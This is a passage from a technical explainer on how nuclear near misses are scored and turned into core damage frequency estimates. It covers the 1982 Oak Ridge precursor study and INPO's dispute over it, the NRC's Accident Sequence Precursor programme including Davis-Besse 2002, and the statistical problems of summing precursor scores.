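Most of the difference comes from high-pressure injection. Basin and colleagues explain that a small pump that normally serves the control rods kept running throughout the fire and could supply about 100 gallons a minute at high pressure. A flow of about 218 gallons a minute, starting 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered. The operators could have raised the pump's output to about 225 gallons a minute by opening one valve, or connected pumps from the neighbouring unit, but they did neither.

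The disagreement was about how to treat a barrier that was available but unused. INPO's 0.05 implies that operators would have found one of these options, or repaired another pump, 19 times out of 20, while the original study's 1.0 implies that they never would have. Both figures are judgements, and a single fire could not show which was closer to the true probability.

### From single events to a rate

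Of the 169 precursors, 52 had at least about a one in a thousand chance of ending in severe core damage, and Minarick and Kukielka called these significant. To estimate a rate, they added up the probabilities for precursors in which an initiating event had occurred and divided by the 432 reactor-years. This gave 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one accident in about 220 reactor-years. They published a range of 1.7 to 4.5 × 10⁻³ because the method could have counted some of the risk twice. For the roughly 70 reactors then operating in the United States, that range meant one accident every three to eight years.

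Three events contributed 1.64 of the total of about 1.94, or 84%. Three Mile Island counted as 1, because the core damage had happened, and the Browns Ferry fire counted as 0.39. The third was an incident in March 1978 at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb cut the power to many of the instruments. The plant's steam generators boiled dry, and the reactor later cooled too fast. Minarick and Kukielka gave this event a probability of 0.25. Without these three events, the estimate would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

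Simply dividing one accident by 432 reactor-years gives a similar rate, 2.3 × 10⁻³, which is the single figure that Sattison's later history gives for the period. The precursors therefore changed the estimate by less than a factor of two. But one accident alone is compatible at 95% confidence with any rate from about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻². In the preface to the report, William Cottrell of Oak Ridge asked whether, as of early 1979, such an accident was likely every 4 years or every 100. He thought the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

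Precursors can in principle narrow that range. Without Three Mile Island, the other precursors contribute a total of about 0.94 expected accidents. But two-thirds of that total comes from Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, so its accuracy depends mainly on the probabilities assigned to those two events.

### The dispute over the total

Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told the boards licensing new reactors that the estimate was much higher than those of past studies and did not represent the regulator's position. He added that changes already ordered after Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and other incidents should remove about 85% of the estimated risk.

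In a September 1982 review, INPO said the figure was thirty times too high. Minogue (1983), who directed the regulator's research office, set out INPO's reasons and answered them on the office's behalf in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*. INPO argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, and that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising. It also thought the failure probabilities were too high and were based partly on irrelevant failures.

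These objections were reasonable, and other reviewers found clear mistakes of the same kind. The owner of the small La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed, and the correction cut the estimated probability of core damage from one loss of power there from 1.8 × 10⁻² to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Some of INPO's other changes did not correct errors. INPO allowed for safety improvements made after 1979, which matter for future risk but could not have prevented an accident in 1975. It also averaged the Three Mile Island accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience worldwide, instead of the 432 in the United States, without searching the additional years for precursors. This reduced the accident's contribution from 1 to 0.27.

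| Contribution | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| *Total rate per reactor-year* | *4.5 × 10⁻³* | *7.6 × 10⁻⁴* |

Minogue concluded that INPO had apparently reached its factor of thirty by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the remaining probabilities. Those sums included hidden faults, which do not belong in the rate. When his office compared the two sets of figures on the same basis, they differed by a factor of four to seven.

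Basin and colleagues thought that a systematic difference in judgement between the two teams explained much of the gap, since INPO's probability was lower for all but one of the events it recalculated. They also noted that the reliability of auxiliary feedwater varied by up to a hundredfold between plants, which made a fivefold disagreement about the average seem small. More than half the auxiliary feedwater failures the study counted had happened at plants whose systems the regulator had rated as rather reliable. This suggests that the ratings, which came from analysing designs, left something out.

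After the reviews, the Oak Ridge team lowered its range to 1.3–3.5 × 10⁻³. The probabilistic risk assessments published by then for individual plants averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴, four to twelve times lower. Different definitions may explain some of this gap. Duke Power, a plant operator, pointed out that the study counted severe core damage while WASH-1400 counted core melt, and thought this alone could account for a factor of ten. The average could also hide large differences between plants, since a few bad ones could produce most of the risk.

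Minogue considered the two sets of results "not inconsistent", given the uncertainties, if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. He justified this by assuming that the changes made afterwards had been effective. That assumption is reasonable for repeats of the same accidents, but all three had surprised the industry in some way, and fixing their causes did not rule out further surprises. An analyst who removes each serious event once plants have fixed its cause will always get a low estimate.

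### The regulator's ranking of the method's uses

Minogue ranked three uses of precursor analysis by reliability. The first was finding the sequences most likely to lead to core damage. He considered the 52 significant events a defensible selection of the most serious among 19,400 reports, whatever their exact probabilities. The second was finding sequences that risk assessments had missed or modelled badly, such as the overcooling at Rancho Seco and the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island.

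He ranked estimating frequencies last, and considered the overall frequency of core damage the least reliable of them. Initiating events are observed directly, but each further branch of the tree depends more on calculation and less on observation. Core damage is at the end of the tree, so its estimate includes the errors from every earlier branch. Even the failure probability for auxiliary feedwater, one of the better-documented branches, was based on only eight events.

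INPO applied its own screening criteria to the 52 events and classed 38 of them as significant, which gives some support to the study's selection. The order within the list was much less reliable. In INPO's recalculation, only four of the study's ten most serious events stayed in the top ten, and Rancho Seco fell from third place to sixteenth.

An important event could also get a low score. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, the closest forerunner of Three Mile Island, got a probability of only about one in a thousand. When the regulator's staff questioned this at the ACRS meeting, Minarick replied that the plant's report gave too little information about how operators had cut back the emergency water injection. Operators at Three Mile Island later made the same mistake, with far worse results.

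Timing could also lower a score. The failure of a shutdown system at Browns Ferry in June 1980 received a preliminary probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because the system had worked correctly not long before. Minogue still considered it a precursor "of considerable importance" because of what it revealed about the system.

The method was therefore more useful for choosing which events to investigate than for determining how dangerous each one had been. The ACRS broadly endorsed the programme, but expected analysts' results to keep differing widely even if they used the same detailed event trees. It asked for estimates of uncertainty, which the 1982 study had not calculated.

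### Two estimates for 1980–81

For 1980 and 1981, the team examined about 8,200 reports in the same way. Minogue gave a preliminary estimate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, based on a draft that listed 56 precursors and had not yet been peer reviewed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the final version in 1984 as *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*. According to Sattison, it contained 58 precursors and the estimate had fallen to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Since the number of precursors had risen slightly, the estimate presumably fell because individual events were assigned lower probabilities.

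Depending on which figure is used, the rate had fallen by a factor of 18 or 28 from the original 1970s estimate of 4.5 × 10⁻³. Most of that fall came from having no more events like Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry or Rancho Seco. If those three events are left out of the earlier period, the rate fell by a factor of only about three to four.

Part of the remaining fall came from real changes, including better auxiliary feedwater systems. The analysts also gave plants partial credit for being able to cool the core in an emergency by injecting water and letting it escape through a relief valve. Plants had adopted formal procedures for this after Three Mile Island. Minogue thought the risk had probably fallen, but he could not say by how much, because only eight events in the new period had a probability above one in a thousand. Even in the final version, the Oak Ridge team could not conclude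 that every decrease was statistically significant.

Two years were also too short to show that events on the scale of Browns Ferry had become rarer. Plants filed reports at a similar rate per reactor-year in both periods, so 8,200 reports imply roughly 180 reactor-years. Three such events had occurred in the previous 432 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of having none in 180 reactor-years would have been more than a quarter.

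## How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses, 1984–2026

The Oak Ridge studies grew into the permanent Accident Sequence Precursor programme at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its analysts still use event trees, now with a separate risk model for each plant instead of the standard trees of 1982.

### Where the events come from

Federal rules require plant owners to report certain failures and shutdowns. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the programme has recently screened about 100 to 200 of these reports a year, compared with thousands a year in the early 1980s.

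The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. When the inspectors find that the owner has done something wrong, NRC staff estimate how much it raised the probability of core damage and rate it with a colour. Green means an increase below 10⁻⁶, white 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red anything higher. The precursor programme usually adopts the colour as its own result.

Unlike an inspection finding, a precursor does not require that someone made a mistake. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a backup diesel generator that failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023. The NRC first treated the failure as the owner's fault, then decided it could not show that. The programme's analysts still scored the failure, at 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other.

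### The two calculations

As in 1982, the calculation depends on whether an initiating event happened. If one did, the score is the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was out of action but there was no initiating event, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage during that time. If both happened, analysts do both calculations and keep the higher result.

An invented plant shows how much the two can differ. It loses off-site power 0.03 times a year and has two diesel generators that each fail independently 1 time in 50. If both fail during a power loss, the core is damaged 1 time in 10.

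- **Power fails while one generator is broken.** The other generator must also fail, so the score is 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 × 10⁻³.
- **One generator is broken for 30 days, but the power stays on.** Core damage would now occur at a rate of 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Thirty days at that rate give about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and subtracting the plant's normal risk hardly changes this.

The same broken generator scores about 400 times higher if a storm happens to cut the power that month.

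Overlapping faults, which the NRC calls windowed events, can matter nearly as much. Suppose the second generator is out for maintenance for five of the 30 days. Any loss of power in those five days would leave the plant with no generator, so the rate of core damage rises to 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 × 10⁻³ a year. Those five days add 4 × 10⁻⁵ to the score, making it about nine times what it was without the overlap. Analysts therefore search the plant's other reports, going back up to a year, for overlapping faults.

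Because the second calculation depends on duration, a serious mistake can get a very low score if someone corrects it quickly. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2 closed a valve by mistake while the matching equipment was down for maintenance, which disabled both halves of an emergency cooling system. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC rated the mistake green. The rating fairly reflects the risk during those four minutes, but a similar mistake could go unnoticed for longer.

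### Thresholds, screening and review

Idaho National Laboratory reads the reports first. It keeps those that describe a complicated shutdown, a serious initiating event or the failure of an important safety system, along with anything else its reviewers think could have led to core damage. This step removes about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can often rule an event out with a quick calculation based on worst-case assumptions.

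A fault counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 10⁻⁶. The threshold is often higher for initiating events. The NRC calculates the score each plant would get if it permanently lost its main feedwater or its condenser, the two normal means of removing heat, and uses the larger score as the threshold if it exceeds 10⁻⁶. This rule has excluded routine shutdowns since 1988.

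As a result, an event at one plant can count as a precursor while a higher-scoring event at another does not. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana cut off-site power to half of the plant's safety equipment. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it did not count as a precursor. A loss of power at South Texas in July scored 4 × 10⁻⁶ and did count as one.

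A score of 10⁻⁴ makes a precursor "important", and 10⁻³ makes it "significant", which means the NRC must report it to Congress.

In a full analysis, the analyst adjusts the plant's model to match the event and calculates a first score without crediting the crew for repairs or improvisation. The analyst then adds the recovery actions that seem realistic and recalculates the score. How much credit to give for recovery was the issue in the dispute over the Browns Ferry fire, and it is still a matter of judgement, but comparing the two scores shows how much that judgement affects the result.

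A second analyst and a branch chief check the work, and senior managers also review anything above the threshold. The plant's owner then has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis. The industry raised its objections to the 1982 study only after publication. Since a decision in 1998, the programme has belonged to the NRC's research office, separate from the staff who license plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor found so far, similar to the one the NTSB wants for close encounters between aircraft.

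### Results for 2024 and the decade before

The programme publishes results every year, and NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June. In 2024, plants filed 165 reports, and the first screening removed 141. Eight of the remaining 24 described precursors. One of the eight covered both reactors at Susquehanna, so the reports yielded nine precursors, and an inspection added a tenth. By comparison, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) listed six precursors.

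Most of the ten were minor. Seven have only a white rating, which places them between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ without giving an exact score. Six involved backup diesel generators or their supporting equipment. Over the three years to 2024 there were 16 precursors with failed generators, matching the programme's record, set in 1990–1992, although the ten-year trend is not statistically significant.

The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period. It tested nine groups of precursors for trends and found only one trend, a decline at boiling-water reactors that was barely statistically significant. With nine tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. The NRC took the absence of any rising trend as a sign that the reactor owners' safety efforts and its own oversight were working.

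That conclusion is stronger for common faults than for the total risk. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of off-site power, account for about 65% of the total risk. At 95% confidence, a count of two is compatible with an expected count of about 0.2 to 7, so only a very large change in the rate of such events would produce a visible trend.

Significant precursors are rarer still. The NRC lists nine since the start of 1984.

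| Date | Reactor | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1984 | LaSalle 1 | Two cooling systems may have been unavailable after a shutdown | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| May 1985 | Hatch 1 | Water fell on a control panel, a relief valve stuck open and emergency injection failed | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | Main feedwater failed and an operator cut off the emergency supply by mistake | 10⁻² |
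| June 1986 | Catawba 1 | A broken weld leaked coolant | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| December 1986 | Turkey Point 3 | Control rods did not insert automatically and a relief valve stuck open | 10⁻³ |
| April 1991 | Shearon Harris | A hidden fault weakened emergency injection for a whole refuelling cycle | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| September 1994 | Wolf Creek | Operators accidentally drained 9,200 gallons of coolant during a shutdown | 3 × 10⁻³ |
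| February 1996 | Catawba 2 | Off-site power failed while one backup generator could not supply its equipment | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | The reactor vessel's head had corroded and two other systems had hidden faults | 6 × 10⁻³ |

There were no more significant precursors up to 2024. For fiscal year 2025, the NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant had qualified as an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

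### Davis-Besse, 2002

The last event in the table is the best known. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island, although a 1985 incident at the same plant, Davis-Besse, has a higher score.

The head of a reactor vessel is a steel cap bolted to the top. At Davis-Besse it was six inches thick, and metal tubes called nozzles passed through it to carry the control-rod machinery. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can corrode carbon steel if the acid stays wet. Some nozzles had cracked, and acid was leaking onto the head.

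The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 to inspect the nozzles. According to NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, on 6 March workers were removing a machine from a nozzle under repair when the nozzle tipped over. The next day, after clearing away the acid deposits, they found a cavity about five inches long and up to five inches wide beside the nozzle.

The steel had corroded through to its stainless-steel lining, which was three-sixteenths of an inch thick according to GAO and three-eighths according to the NRC's overview. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

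If the lining had burst, coolant would have escaped through the head. Emergency pumps would have injected water from a storage tank until the tank ran low, then recirculated the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building. But that September the owner, FirstEnergy, discovered that loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump's screen. In October it found that debris in the recirculated water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed together for at least a year, so the barriers behind the lining were also weak.

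### How the NRC scored it

No initiating event had occurred, so the analysts calculated the increase in the probability of core damage over the previous year. To do this, they needed the probability that the head would fail in that year, even though it had not. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treats the size of the cavity as uncertain. Experts judged how large it might have been a year before the discovery, and the analysts combined these judgments with a range of possible growth rates to simulate how the cavity might have developed. They then estimated how often the head would have broken open and how large the hole would have been.

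| Size of leak | Usual frequency per year | Estimate for Davis-Besse | Chance that the sump clogs | Chance that cooling is then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Small | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.4 |

The estimates for Davis-Besse add up to about a one-in-five chance that the reactor would have leaked that year. A small leak was the most likely, but large leaks contributed about 70% of the score. Before rounding, the probability of a large leak was 0.026, and 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 is 0.0042. Including the chance that operators would fail to switch the pumps to the sump raises this to 0.0044.

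Medium leaks added about 0.0012. After a medium leak, the high-pressure pumps would have failed during recirculation, so operators would have had to cool the reactor quickly enough to use other pumps. The analysts estimated a 6% chance that operators would fail to do this. Small leaks and other sequences bring the total to about 0.006.

The analysts could not calculate a formal range of uncertainty, so they varied their assumptions. The results ranged from 2 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻², excluding cases the analysts considered unrealistic. The event would have counted as significant anywhere in that range.

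The NRC's older models of pressurised-water reactors all gave the sump a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing, a figure from a 1989 study. There was little reason to check the figure, because leaks large enough to need the sump were so rare that it barely affected the overall risk. By 2002, research suggested that sumps at many plants were far more likely than that to clog. At Davis-Besse, the corroded head made large leaks thousands of times more likely than usual, which made the sump the most important barrier in the calculation.

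### What the NRC could have known beforehand

The NRC had estimated the risk at Davis-Besse a few months before the discovery. After inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at the Oconee plant in 2001, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

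According to GAO, the NRC's staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break off, and a 2.7 × 10⁻³ chance that this would lead to core damage. Multiplying the two gives a core damage risk of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The NRC put the risk for the seven extra weeks of operation at about 5 × 10⁻⁶, though seven weeks' share of the annual figure would be closer to 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The calculation left out corrosion. GAO's consultants also criticised the NRC for giving no uncertainty range, and said the annual rate was above the level the agency normally accepted for licence changes. NRC officials replied that the delay was short and that they had accepted higher temporary risks at other plants.

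The 2005 analysis includes several narrower calculations, which show how the estimate grew as analysts took more into account.

| What the calculation includes | Period | Increase in the probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| A nozzle breaking off | Six weeks | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A nozzle breaking off | One year | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The cavity as well | One year | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The sump and pump faults as well | One year | 6 × 10⁻³ |

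The first row is close to the NRC's figure from 2001, so the staff had estimated the one danger they considered reasonably well. Most of the thousandfold difference between the first and last rows comes from faults they did not know about or did not include. Even knowing about the cavity in March 2002, analysts using the standard model would have got a score about ten times too low, because nobody had yet found the other two faults. Part of that tenfold difference also reflects newer research on sumps in general.

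There had been signs of the corrosion for years. Unexplained coolant leakage had risen from at most 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. Staff cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and rust kept appearing in the filters of the radiation monitors. Inspectors knew about these problems but did not realise what they meant. The leakage was well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, and FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

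None of this involved a failed safety system that the precursor programme could score. From 2000, the NRC also limited its inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the signs of leakage no longer appeared in them. Davis-Besse had only green ratings until the discovery. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the NRC's top performance category for 2025, but a plant can earn good ratings while it has a dangerous hidden fault, as Davis-Besse did.

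*Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, which draws lessons for the US Department of Energy, describes the corrosion as more of a first-of-a-kind event than the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, whose warning signs were more obvious. This is only partly convincing, because two US plants had found significant corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987, according to GAO. In 1994 an internal NRC memo discussed the possibility of acid leaking through a cracked nozzle. It concluded that the problem was not urgent because the head would stay sound for at least six to nine years. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle had been leaking for six to eight years when workers found the cavity.

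In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The final precursor score came in January 2005, ten months after the NRC let the repaired plant restart.

### Gaps in the models and the reports

Most of the plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, although analysts have included earthquakes since 2018 and high winds since 2020 when scoring hidden faults. This is a serious gap, because the Browns Ferry fire scored higher than any other precursor except Three Mile Island. For plants without a fire model, analysts make a rougher judgement from the owner's studies or, if those aren't available, from assessments made in the mid-1990s.

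Some faults also never appear in the reports. If a safety system has two or more parallel sets of equipment and only one fails, the owner usually does not have to report it. Inspectors catch some of these failures. The tenth precursor of 2024, for example, was the failure of a generator at Waterford during a 24-hour test, which the owner had not reported.

Unreported faults are a particular problem for windowed events, because an analyst who does not know about the second fault will score the first as if it had occurred alone. Faster analysis has made this more likely, since analysts sometimes finish before a plant reports the other fault. They do not redo completed analyses, but they do look for the overlap when they examine the later report, though only if it passes the first screening.

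## Turning scored events into an accident frequency, 1985–2018

A score describes a single event. To estimate how often a whole fleet of reactors has an accident, the simplest method adds up the scores of all the events in a period and divides by the exposure T, in reactor-years:

estimated frequency = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) / T

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, derive this from the expected number of accidents. Each condition i that could lead to core damage, such as a loss of power or a stuck valve, arises during the period with probability cᵢ. If it arises, it leads to core damage with probability pᵢ. The expected number of accidents is the sum of cᵢ × pᵢ over all such conditions. Nobody knows the values of cᵢ, but the operating record shows which conditions arose. An analyst can therefore count pᵢ for each condition that arose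 and zero for the rest, which gives cᵢ × pᵢ on average for each condition. The total then equals the expected number of accidents on average, as long as each possible accident belongs to only one condition.

To measure the uncertainty, Wheatley and colleagues treat the number of precursors as a Poisson variable and each score as an independent draw. The standard error of the total is then roughly the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The three largest events in the 1982 study scored 1, 0.39 and 0.25, which gives a standard error of about 1.1, and the smaller events hardly change this. The study's total was 1.94 expected accidents, so the standard error from chance alone was more than half the total, even if every score was correct.

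### Counting the same risk twice

An example shows how the sum can go wrong. An initiating event happens 0.1 times per reactor-year, and its only barrier is out of action 1% of the time. In 1,000 reactor-years there are on average 100 initiating events, one of which happens while the barrier is out, so the true expected number of accidents is 1.

An analyst who scores everything in the record gets a different answer:

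- The 100 initiating events score 0.01 each, which adds up to 1.0.
- The barrier is out of action for ten years in total. At 0.1 initiating events a year, that adds another 1.0.

The sum is 2.0, double the true figure. An accident here needs an initiating event and a missing barrier at the same time, and the analyst has counted that coincidence twice, once when scoring the initiating event and once when scoring the missing barrier. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, also show that the sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the accident rate.

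The 1982 study left hidden faults out of its rate, which avoids this problem, but the total can still be too high if the analyst mixes two ways of scoring initiating events. In the example, one of the 100 initiating events becomes an accident. If the analyst scores that event 1 because the barrier had failed, and still scores the other 99 at 0.01 each, the 100 scores add up to 1.99. Scoring all 100 by what was likely beforehand, or all 100 by what happened, would give a total of 1 on average.

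Reviewers criticised Minarick and Kukielka's study for "the mixing of actual statistics and conditional probabilities", according to its 1984 sequel. Wheatley and colleagues make a similar objection to the score of 1 for Three Mile Island. The relief valve that stuck open there might have closed, so the same circumstances would not always lead to core damage.

The inflation grows with the number of barriers. The invented water-treatment plant with three independent barriers had a true rate of 0.125 catastrophes a year. The table shows what an analyst would get by scoring all 1,000 of its yearly disturbances.

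| What stopped the disturbance | Expected number per year | Score for each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | 950 | 0.05³ | 0.119 |
| Automatic cut-off | 47.5 | 0.05² | 0.119 |
| Operator | 2.375 | 0.05 | 0.119 |
| Nothing (a catastrophe) | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| *Total* | *1,000* | | *0.481* |

The total is nearly four times the true rate, because each row is close to a complete estimate by itself. In reactor data the inflation is probably smaller than the number of barriers would suggest, because the NRC's thresholds exclude routine shutdowns, which correspond to the first row.

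### Alternatives to the sum

One remedy is to choose a single stage and count everything that reaches it. At the water-treatment plant, the analyst could multiply all 1,000 disturbances by 0.05³, the 50 that get past the software check by 0.05², or the 2.5 that also get past the cut-off by 0.05. Each method gives 0.125 expected accidents. The first has the least random error, since chance varies a count of 1,000 by only about 3%, but it relies on three assumed failure probabilities. The last relies on only one, but a count of 2.5 varies by more than 60%. If the cut-off and the operator share a sensor without the analyst knowing, all three methods are wrong by the same factor of five.

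In the early 1990s, statisticians proposed more formal replacements for the sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared the sum with estimators by Cooke and Goossens, by Bier and by Abramson. It applied all four to US precursors from 1990 to 1993, partly to find out how much the sum's upward bias mattered in practice. Because the true core damage frequency was unknown, the comparison could show only how far the estimates differed from one another, and the paper's judgements about bias came from theory alone.

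Simulation avoids this difficulty because the analyst chooses the true accident rate, generates artificial precursors from it and checks how close each estimator comes. Bier and Yi (1995) tested several estimators this way in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. A simulation can reveal a biased or erratic estimator, but it cannot show that real plants behave like the simulated ones.

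In the one-barrier example, an analyst can avoid the double count by multiplying the two observed rates: 0.1 initiating events a year times 1% unavailability gives the correct frequency of 0.001 accidents a year. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, show that such a product is correct only under special conditions. In general, the accident frequency is the product plus a covariance, which measures whether initiating events tend to occur when the barrier is out. Using the product alone therefore assumes that the plant's covariance is zero.

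Suppose maintenance both disables the barrier and causes disturbances, so that initiating events happen 0.5 times a year while the barrier is out, but the average over all 1,000 years is still 0.1. There are then 5 accidents in the ten years without the barrier, instead of 1. The product still gives 1, and even the double-counted sum gives only 2.

Wortman and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption makes estimates too optimistic. That is true if the covariance is positive, as in this example, but it could also be negative, for instance if operators postpone risky work while a safety system is under repair. Few data exist to measure the covariance, because plants rarely have an initiating event and a failed barrier together. Bier and Yi (1995), in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, addressed this general kind of dependence by combining the records with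 prior knowledge.

### Combining precursors with earlier estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst believed before seeing the data. The analyst then updates it with the observed events. Johnson and Rasmuson's version uses successes as well as failures, so a barrier that works when needed lowers the estimate.

Auxiliary feedwater shows how much the prior can affect the estimate. WASH-1400 had given it a failure probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per call, while the 1982 study counted the equivalent of 6.1 failures in 5,624 calls, or 1.1 × 10⁻³. An analyst who treats the WASH-1400 figure as one failure in 27,000 calls and adds it to the 1982 count gets 7.1 failures in about 32,600 calls, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. An analyst who trusts WASH-1400 less and gives it a tenth of that weight gets 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times as high.

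We cannot tell from the records which weight is right. The 1984 sequel, which pooled failures from 1969 to 1981, put the probability at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. That is close to the estimate from the stronger prior, but the Oak Ridge team had also changed its methods by then. The choice of prior would hardly matter with thousands of failures, but analysts use precursors when they have only a few failures.

Johnson and Rasmuson also propose measuring how close the industry came to an accident in a period by the probability, given the record, of at least one accident. Unlike a sum of scores, this can never exceed 1. A simple version for 1969–79 multiplies together the chances that each precursor would end safely. Leaving out Three Mile Island, these are 0.61 for the Browns Ferry fire, 0.75 for Rancho Seco and about 0.74 for all the smaller events together, which gives a 0.34 chance of no accident. If the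 1982 scores were right, US reactors had about a two-in-three chance of a core damage accident from these events alone.

### The 2018 study of reactors worldwide

Wheatley and colleagues used the sum to compare reactor fleets, although they knew about the double counting, and they called their results rough. For the United States, they used the NRC's published scores. No other country had published such scores, so elsewhere they converted ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7, into approximate probabilities.

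The ratings came from a database that Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*. It contains about 900 events, more than 90% of them with official sources. The scale is a crude measure of near misses, because an event that harmed nobody can score at most 3, even if it had more than a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster. Reporting also varies by region. North America accounts for 55% of the relevant power-plant events but only 29% of the world's operating experience, while northern and western Europe have 23% of the events and 37% of the experience. American plants may have had more trouble, but their regulator also publishes far more about it.

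The table gives the study's estimates of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. It keeps the major accidents apart from the other precursors.

| Region | Reactor-years | Other precursors | Major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | none |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | none |
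| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The Fukushima figure covers two sites. The 2011 tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. It also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away, where one external power line survived and the staff kept all four reactors safe. The total implies a score of about 0.1 for each of those four. One earthquake endangered all seven reactors, so they are much weaker evidence about the underlying rate than seven separate events would be.

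For the United States, the study reports that core damage frequency fell by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, which it attributes to improvements the NRC then required. Its own figures imply that the frequency fell only about 40-fold, from an earlier rate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year to an average of 6 × 10⁻⁵ from 1980 onwards. A hundredfold fall would mean a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which could be true of the later years but not of the whole period.

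Wheatley and colleagues conclude that experience supports the figures in current US risk assessments, which are below 10⁻⁴ and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵ for the best plants. This support is only partly independent, because the events come from the record but the NRC scores them with risk models of the same kind. If the models underestimate the chance of core damage after a loss of power, every precursor that involves a loss of power will get too low a score, and the sum will agree with the models because it shares their error. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the scored precursors are complete and representative.

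The study also uses the frequency to estimate how much accidents add to the cost of electricity. At 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year and an average cost of $100 billion per accident, the expected loss is $10 million per reactor-year. For a reactor that generates 10 terawatt-hours a year, that adds about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average cost is very uncertain because a few disasters account for most of the recorded losses.

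### Sequences missing from the models

Risk models can also be wrong because they omit some of the ways an accident could happen. Wheatley and colleagues, citing a 2010 NRC report, write that the agency's models did not capture 30% of US precursors of more than negligible significance between 2000 and 2010.

That percentage is a share of events, not of risk. If the missing precursors were on average as dangerous as the others, a model without them would give a frequency 30% too low, which is a small error for this field, but the error could be much larger if they were more dangerous. In the 1984 sequel, about 47% of the estimated risk for pressurised-water reactors came from sequences that did not easily fit the standard event trees.

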